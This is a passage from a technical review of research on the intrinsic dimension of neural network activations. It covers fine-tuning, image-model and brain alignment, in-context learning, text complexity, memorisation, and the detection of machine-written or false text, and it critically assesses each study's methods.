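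In another experiment, a model had to keep track of a user's requests during a conversation. The mean local dimension was a better guide than the validation loss to when training should stop. The validation loss was lowest after about 7,500 training batches, which would usually be a reason to stop. But the share of turns in which the model had every request right kept rising, and the mean local dimension kept falling, until both levelled off after about 25,000 batches.

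Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on new data, can also lower the dimension for one kind of text while barely changing it for others. *Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues and compared the estimates for the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. For unseen text from that collection, the average estimate fell by 1.19 standard deviations. The change was 0.10 standard deviations for Wikipedia and 0.08 for Reddit comments. When the training text came from Reddit instead, only the Reddit estimates changed noticeably.

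In some models, fine-tuning lowers the dimension estimates only for the data used in fine-tuning. In GPT-2-medium, however, fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered the estimates for Wikipedia but raised them for both the dialogues and the Reddit comments.

The tokens were the same before and after fine-tuning, so a different choice of texts cannot explain the drop. Fine-tuning may have simplified how the model represents the dialogues, but it may also have changed the share of neighbourhoods that contain only one word. Measuring that share before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

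### Vision models and brain recordings

A low dimension could also distinguish better models from worse ones after training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, tested this on pretrained image models and on brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. They used the MLE to estimate the local dimension of each model's activations for the same images. To measure a model's alignment with the brain, they trained a linear regression to predict brain activity from the activations and scored its predictions on held-out images. They measured alignment between models the same way, predicting one model's activations from another's.

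The main analysis covers ConvNeXt models, a family of convolutional networks that come in many sizes. When local dimension was estimated with 100 neighbours, models with lower dimension tended to have higher accuracy on ImageNet and to align more closely with both the most accurate model and an area of the visual cortex that responds to bodies. These relationships were slightly weaker but still statistically significant across 51 models from four families. Two other estimators produced similar trends.

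Larger models had lower dimensions, with a correlation of −0.756 between dimension and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Yu and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why scaling up improves a model. But model size correlates at 0.949 with accuracy, and this complicates the claim that dimension predicts generalisation. If size affected accuracy and dimension separately, and the two had no other connection, they would still correlate at about

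−0.756 × 0.949 ≈ −0.72.

We would therefore expect a strong negative correlation between dimension and accuracy from size alone. Comparing models of equal size would better test whether dimension adds any information about accuracy.

The relationship was strongest with few neighbours, weakened as the number grew, and sometimes changed sign. Yu and colleagues conclude that local structure matters, not the shape of the whole cloud. The change of sign is surprising because, in a cloud of about 15 dimensions, going from 50 to 1,000 neighbours increases the neighbourhood's radius by only 22%. Clusters could explain it, as they do for language-model activations that share a final word. Yu and colleagues' plots show distinct clusters in the whole cloud, and a large neighbourhood may span several of them.

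| Analysis | Neighbours used |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt models, all three comparisons | 100 |
| Four model families, accuracy and alignment between models | 50 |
| Four model families, alignment with the brain | 1,000 |

For the mixed set of models, Yu and colleagues chose the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in the ConvNeXt analysis, which tends to exaggerate a correlation when some of the same models appear in both analyses. Using 1,000 neighbours for brain alignment also fits poorly with the claim that only local structure matters. The direction of the relationship with brain alignment is not entirely clear either, because Yu and colleagues describe it as negative in the main results but positive in the results for individual participants. This could be a slip in the wording or an effect of scale.

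*IdEst* estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations to judge image models trained without labels, and reports that this estimate correlates well with performance on later tasks. The estimate can help in choosing between models even if dimension is only an effect of what makes them good.

### Correlation and cause

To show that low dimension causes good generalisation, researchers would have to change the dimension while keeping other influences fixed. Brown and colleagues changed regularisation, which affects the dimension but also the size of the parameters, the features in early layers and the speed of learning. Any of these could explain the correlation between dimension and accuracy. In the grokking experiments, a network's dimension and accuracy may both change because it has learned the arithmetic rule.

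Brown and colleagues propose training networks to lower LLID directly. A useful version of that experiment would compare networks with the same size, data and weight decay, and penalise high LLID in only half of them. Even then, training might lower LLID by changing the distances between neighbours without producing a simpler solution, so the experiment would also need a measure of complexity that does not depend on those distances.

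*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses an intervention to test what grammatical ability in BERT depends on, and it also contains an exception to the simplicity argument. The study followed BERT models through pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to fill in missing words. During pretraining, some parts of the attention mechanism abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty that suppressed this kind of attention, the grammatical ability did not develop. Because the penalty changed the attention pattern directly, the result is good evidence that the ability depends on that pattern.

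Chen and colleagues measured dimension with TwoNN but did not intervene on it. Dimension fell for most of pretraining but rose between the appearance of the attention pattern and the improvement in grammar. The models' loss was dropping steeply in this period, which they call a memorisation phase, in which a model takes in information quickly. Someone who treated every rise in dimension as a sign of overfitting would have stopped training just before the models learned grammar.

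### Learning from examples in the prompt

The most direct test on larger language models compares two ways of adapting them to a task. In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while fine-tuning changes the parameters. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on eight classification and question-answering tasks, using four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each task, they applied TwoNN to the last-token activations of 5,000 prompts and averaged the estimates over the layers.

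The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks and the average difference in dimension from the same models with no examples in the prompt.

| Method | Average accuracy | Change in dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 example in the prompt | 51.7% | +4.8 |
| 2 examples | 56.7% | +11 |
| 5 examples | 60.4% | +13 |
| 10 examples | 61.8% | +13 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 72.0% | +0.6 |

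Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 22 percentage points and hardly changed the dimension. Putting ten examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 12 points and the dimension by 13. Fine-tuning therefore gave higher accuracy and a lower dimension than in-context learning, as the simplicity argument predicts, but adding examples to the prompt raised both. Janapati and Ji conclude that dimension may have no direct relationship with accuracy.

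They propose using a high dimension as a guide to how many examples to include in a prompt. In five of six experiments, the number of examples that gave the highest dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

The prompt design may explain much of the increase. Each prompt had its own random selection of examples, so the last token's activation could vary with the examples as well as the question. This would add directions of variation unrelated to the complexity of the model's solution. Giving every prompt the same examples would test this explanation, because only the question would then differ.

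Over 15 passes through the fine-tuning data, the dimension sometimes fell at first and then generally rose. Janapati and Ji observed that the models tended to overfit after about four passes, so the later rise resembles the one in the emotion classifier. But they found no general relationship between dimension and validation accuracy that would show when to stop training. Large gains in accuracy sometimes came with a drop in dimension, whereas earlier work had found that the two rose together.

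Studies also disagree on whether fine-tuning a model or putting examples in its prompt leads to a higher dimension. In earlier work on one of the same question sets, Diego Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often had a higher dimension than models with examples in the prompt. Janapati and Ji found that models with examples in the prompt had the higher dimension on all eight tasks when the prompts contained at least five examples. They fine-tuned only small sets of added parameters, so their results may not apply when all of a model's parameters are fine-tuned.

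## Dimension as a measure of how complex an input is

Researchers also compare estimated dimension across texts in a fixed model to test whether harder or richer text lies in a higher-dimensional neighbourhood. The estimates differ systematically between kinds of text, but it is much less clear that a higher estimate means a more complex text, because casual personal remarks can have far higher estimates than dense technical writing.

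### Scoring single excerpts

Domenichelli and colleagues scored excerpts of up to 100 tokens against their fixed reference set. They used the last token's activation from an early, a middle and a late layer of Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. In Pythia, the average ESS score with 1,000 neighbours was 38 at layer 2, 108 at layer 16 and 77 at layer 31. Scores also varied widely between excerpts at the same layer, with a standard deviation of 43 at layer 16.

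To find out what the scores depend on, they described each excerpt by 43 linguistic features, such as its length, its share of nouns and the depth of its grammatical structure. They added three measures of how rare its tokens are. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the score from these 46 numbers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained on excerpts not used in training. Guessing the average every time would give an R² of about 0.

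| Predictors | Layer | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 linguistic and rarity features | Early | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.270 |
| 46 linguistic and rarity features | Middle | 0.505 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| 46 linguistic and rarity features | Late | 0.263 | 0.432 | 0.311 |
| 46 common words | Middle | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.258 |

The features predicted the scores best in the middle layers, where the average score was also highest. They predicted the scores better than a list of 46 common words did, and leaving out the three rarity measures made almost no difference. The relationship develops during training. In Pythia's layer 16, R² rose from 0.197 after 512 training steps to 0.479 after 8,000, close to its final value.

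The pattern across layers was the same with the MLE, but the predictions were only about half as good, with R² between 0.239 and 0.268 in the middle layers. The MLE gave an average dimension of 27 in the Pythia layer where ESS gave 108. Part of this gap is MLE error, since the MLE's estimates were much too low on a test cloud known to have 100 dimensions.

R² also rose with neighbourhood size. In Qwen's middle layer, it went from 0.173 with 10 neighbours to 0.609 with 3,000, a fifth of the reference set. Domenichelli and colleagues attribute the rise to more stable estimates. But two similar excerpts share most of their 3,000 neighbours, so as the neighbourhood grows, the score depends more on which region of the reference set an excerpt falls in. Features that reveal an excerpt's genre would predict that region well. All the reference excerpts came from The Pile, and the ranking of excerpts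 might change with a reference set that had more fiction and fewer scientific papers.

The scores are only partly related to how well the model predicts the text. Domenichelli and colleagues compared them with perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that occur. The rank correlation in the middle layers was 0.373 for Pythia, 0.490 for Qwen and 0.159 for Apertus, and it was weaker in the early and late layers. A random forest given only perplexity had an R² near or below zero, but this is a harsh test because a forest with a single input easily fits noise. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.49 share about 24% of their variance, so perplexity carries some information about Qwen's scores, although less than the linguistic features do.

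### Technical and personal writing

In the middle layers of all three models, excerpts with more common nouns and longer words, which make a text harder to read, had lower scores. Excerpts with more pronouns had higher scores in Pythia and Qwen, and those with more grammatical subjects had higher scores in Qwen and Apertus. In Pythia's layer 16, the title of a biochemistry paper about measuring acids in cultured mammalian cells scored 51, while the sentence "In other news: I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth" scored 199, more than two standard deviations above the average.

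Most readers would find the scientific title harder than the casual remark, and it takes more specialised knowledge to understand. The estimate instead describes how many ways an excerpt's neighbours differ from one another. The title's neighbours are probably other scientific titles, which follow a few fixed patterns, while the remark may have neighbours on almost any subject. Domenichelli and colleagues similarly suggest that technical passages form more regular neighbourhoods. They describe their scores as a property of the model's representations, not as a measure of the complexity of the language itself.

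Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found the same order using a different point cloud, all the tokens in one text. The persistent-homology dimension averaged between 7.5 and 8 for scientific and technical texts, between 8 and 9 for news and encyclopaedia articles, and between 9 and 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction. The order was nearly identical with activations from Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa. The low scores of technical text therefore do not come only from using ESS or the last token.

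Repeated words probably explain part of the difference in these token clouds. The estimates were higher for texts with a more varied vocabulary (a correlation of 0.47 in Gemma) and lower for texts whose neighbouring sentences share content words (−0.40). Scientific writing repeats its technical terms. A simple case with TwoNN shows how much repetition can matter. Suppose that the second neighbour is 5% farther away than the first for 80% of a text's tokens. The other 20% are words that occur exactly twice, and each one's twin is half as far away as its next neighbour. The average logarithm of the ratios is then

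0.8 × log 1.05 + 0.2 × log 2 ≈ 0.178,

and the estimate is about 5.6. Without the repeated words it would be about 20.

Pedashenko and colleagues compared elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of 189 texts with the same content. The average estimated dimension was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. However, even the elementary versions had higher estimates than scientific papers, so dimension tracked difficulty within this set of texts but not between genres.

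The estimate can also rise when a text gains no new ideas. When Pedashenko and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of every word, with each word scrambled the same way every time, the median estimate rose from 8.7 to 11.2 in Gemma and from 8.1 to 10.3 in Qwen, but barely changed in RoBERTa. Scrambling probably raises the estimate because the models split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, and less common ones.

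They also tried to change the dimension by rewriting texts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find features associated with high or low dimension. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote 40 human texts to match each feature's description. Rewriting for features linked to high dimension, such as a personal or conversational tone, raised the average dimension to between 8.9 and 9.6. Rewriting for features linked to low dimension, such as formal academic style, sometimes raised the estimate, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a personal style raises the dimension, but not that a formal style lowers it.

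### Matched sentence pairs

Real texts differ in many ways at once. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, instead compared sentences that differ in one respect, where linguists or psychologists already consider one version more complex. They tested three contrasts:

- **Subordination and coordination.** "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering" nests one clause inside another, while the same sentence with "and" puts them side by side. The main test used chains of four clauses.
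- **Centre-embedding and right-branching.** "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" separates the subject from its verb. "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" does not, and people find it easier to process.
- **Ambiguous and unambiguous attachment.** In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either person could have given birth. Replacing "friend" with "boy" removes the ambiguity.

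They ran the sentences through six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and applied TwoNN to the last-token activations. Each cloud had 10,000 points, one per sentence, or 2,176 for the ambiguity contrast. As a check, they measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. Average surprisal was higher for the more complex version in every model and contrast.

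| More complex version | Extra surprisal per token, range over six models | Layers where it has the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | 0.24 to 0.76 | From around the middle-layer peak onwards |
| Centre-embedding | 0.14 to 0.40 | Mostly before the peak |
| Ambiguous attachment | 0.02 to 0.11 | Most layers, by a small margin |

Vocabulary does not explain these differences, because the two sentences in each pair end with the same word. Nor do more varied inputs explain the gap between subordination and coordination, since both sets of sentences contain the same eight choices of noun and verb. The model must therefore process the same choices differently in the two structures.

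One possible explanation is that the last activation keeps more of the earlier words when they affect the meaning of the final clause. The final clause in a chain of "that" is what somebody doubts or babbles about, whereas in a chain of "and" it means the same whatever comes before it. Two results fit this explanation. The gap was clear with four clauses but slight or absent with two, and in five of the six models, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the subordinated cloud predicted its neighbours in the coordinated cloud better than the reverse. Baroni and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that the subordinated sentences carry extra information.

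The centre-embedded sentences show that the ranking can depend on the layer. After the middle-layer peak, the difference disappeared or reversed, and in four of the six models the easier right-branching sentences had the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues point out that the right-branching sentences end inside a nested clause. The reversal is easier to explain if each layer's estimate reflects the information that the last token carries there, because a measure of a sentence's overall difficulty should give the same order at every layer.

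Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. Removing a layer usually changed more predictions for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four models, removing layers around the peak in dimension was particularly damaging. This suggests that those layers matter for processing nested sentences, but it does not show that their high dimension matters, because removing a layer also removes everything else it does.

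### Nonlinear and linear dimension

Compositionality means that a sentence's meaning depends on its words and on how grammar combines them. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) controlled this property by generating 17-word sentences from a fixed grammar. In the basic version, they chose each word independently from a list of 50 for its position, which they count as 12 degrees of freedom. In other versions, they chose neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three degrees of freedom. They also shuffled the words of each sentence to destroy its grammar.

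They measured the dimension of the last-token activations of 10,000 sentences at a time, using both TwoNN and the number of principal components needed to reach 99% of the variance. They also compressed each data set with gzip, because more varied text compresses less. The two measures of dimension moved in the same direction when the number of independent choices changed, and in opposite directions when the words were out of order.

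| Change to the sentences | TwoNN estimate | Principal components | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer independent word choices | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Shuffled words | Falls sharply | Rises | Rises |

In seven of the nine models, the number of principal components had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the compressed size. The TwoNN estimate had correlations between −0.36 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the superficial variety of the text, while nonlinear dimension reflects meaning that the model builds from its parts. Evidence from training supports the claim about nonlinear dimension. Early in training, the TwoNN estimate differed between the versions with many and few independent choices, even when the words were shuffled. After about 1,000 steps, when the models' scores on language tests began to rise, this difference had mostly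 disappeared for shuffled text but remained for grammatical text.

Linear dimension depends on the model's width as well as on the surface variety of the text. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the number of principal components grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the TwoNN estimate stayed roughly constant. The same sentences therefore have a larger linear dimension in a wider model.

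The choice of final words may also explain part of the contrast. Every grammatical sentence ends with one of 50 words for jobs, while a shuffled sentence can end with any of its words, so the shuffled cloud covers many more final words. This spreads the whole cloud over more linear directions. It also leaves fewer sentences per final word, which can lower a neighbour-based estimate. Final words cannot explain the whole contrast, because Cheng and colleagues found the same fall when they shuffled text without changing how often each final word appeared.

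TwoNN estimates put the grammatical versions in the right order by degrees of freedom, but they do not give the number of independent choices in a sentence. In fully trained models, the estimates for the versions with 12 and 3 degrees of freedom differed by about 25, rather than nine. A choice between 50 words is a single choice in the grammar, yet the activations for those words can spread out in many directions.

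Shuffled text is the clearest evidence against treating dimension as a general measure of complexity. It is less predictable and harder to compress than grammatical text, but its last-token dimension is much lower. Shuffling has the opposite effect on the token cloud of a single prompt, raising its dimension, so whether shuffled text counts as simpler or more complex depends on which point cloud is measured as well as on what complexity means.

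### Surprisal and sentence endings

Text that is hard to predict might also take more dimensions to represent. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* tested this by comparing each prompt's average surprisal with the dimension of its token cloud, estimated from the nearest two neighbours. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, prompts with higher average surprisal had higher-dimensional token clouds. The correlation was strongest around the middle-layer peak and was significant everywhere except in Pythia's last layer.

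The paper explains the link through the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary and then into probabilities. Suppose the model considers D next words and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average entropy, which is the surprisal the model itself expects, is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ log D − 0.42.

In this idealised case, going from 10 possible words to 20 raises the average entropy from 1.93 to 2.60, so a cloud with more dimensions goes with higher entropy. In Llama, the log dimension of the word scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the average entropy, and so accounted for about 18% of its variation.

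Pedashenko and colleagues argue that the dimension of the activations and the entropy of the model's predictions have no necessary connection. Multiplying every activation by the same large number leaves the dimension unchanged but makes the predictions almost certain, so their entropy falls towards zero. In their data, dimension correlated with a text's loss, which measures its surprisal, but only weakly once they divided the loss by the text's length.

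Length does not explain the correlation in *The Geometry of Tokens*, since all its prompts were equally long. Part of the disagreement with Pedashenko and colleagues may come from the choice of layer, because they discuss last-layer activations and the correlation was strongest in the middle of the network. Repetition may also contribute to the correlation, because it makes a prompt easier to predict and lowers the dimension estimate. Comparing prompts with equal repetition would test this.

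*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* measured local dimension and surprisal for every word of several English stories in Qwen3-4B. Dimension was highest at the last word of a sentence, whereas surprisal was highest immediately after the sentence boundary. People reading the same stories one word at a time also slowed down most at the last word of a sentence.

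The comparison with reading time is useful because reading time measures difficulty independently of the model. But a shared peak at sentence endings is only one point of agreement. People may slow down there to work out the meaning of the whole sentence, while the model's activations may vary more because the next token is usually a punctuation mark that can follow many kinds of sentence. Comparing the two measures on words inside sentences would be a stronger test. The paper also covers only one model and one language.

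### Memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. If dimension measures complexity, low-dimensional passages should be easier to memorise. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested this on 1,000 passages of 150 tokens from The Pile, the training data of the GPT-Neo models. Arnold gave four of these models, with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, the start of each passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the rest exactly.

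Arnold estimated the dimension of each passage by applying TwoNN to the cloud of its tokens' BERT activations. Because the GPT-Neo models, not BERT, produced the memorised text, the estimate cannot be a side effect of memorisation in those models.

The relationship between dimension and memorisation depended on how often a passage occurred in the training data. Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, the chance of memorisation fell as dimension rose, in models of every size. With 10 to 100 copies, it still fell in the large models but rose slightly in the small ones. With 100 to 1,000 copies, dimension made almost no difference. Arnold interprets this as high dimension suppressing memorisation when a model has seen a passage only a few times.

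Arnold's examples suggest another explanation. A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town and its boats had a dimension of 9.07. Privacy policies often share sentences that differ only slightly, and Arnold counted only exact copies. A model may therefore have seen the privacy policy many more times than Arnold's count. Matching passages on the number of near-copies as well as exact copies would show whether dimension still predicts memorisation.

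Random error is less of a concern because, with 150 tokens, the relative error of TwoNN is about 8%, which is small compared with the difference between 2 and 9.

### Machine-written and false text

In 2023, Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues used the persistent-homology dimension to tell human from machine writing. They treated the token activations of each text as a cloud of points, as Pedashenko and colleagues did later. Texts by early GPT models had a lower dimension than human texts, and this difference was enough to build a simple detector. According to Pedashenko and colleagues, the difference has shrunk for newer models. Early models often repeated themselves, and repetition lowers the estimate, so the detector may have worked partly by recognising repetitive writing.

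A single cut-off for detecting machine text is unreliable because dimension varies by genre, even when machine text scores lower on average. A human-written scientific abstract typically has a dimension below 8, and a story has one around 10, so a machine-written story can score somewhat below a human one and still score above the abstract. A detector would need to compare each text with others of the same genre, and would need enough tokens. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates for them were unstable.

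Fan Yin and colleagues applied local intrinsic dimension to truthfulness in 2024. According to Pedashenko and colleagues' summary, the estimates were higher and more variable for fabricated answers than for truthful ones. Later findings on genre complicate this use, because a true personal story may have a high dimension, and a made-up scientific abstract may have a low one if it follows a familiar format. A fair test would compare true and false answers to the same questions, with similar length and style.

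Researchers interpret a high estimate in opposite ways. Yin and colleagues treat it as a warning of error, while Pedashenko and colleagues attribute it to the emotion, characters and personal voice in fiction, and Baroni and colleagues to the extra structure of a nested sentence. Defective text can also produce extreme values. Pedashenko and colleagues found very high values for text made of disconnected fragments and very low values for text stuck in a loop, and they warn against using dimension as a single measure of difficulty. A researcher cannot tell from a high estimate alone whether an answer is a lively anecdote, a false claim or nonsense.
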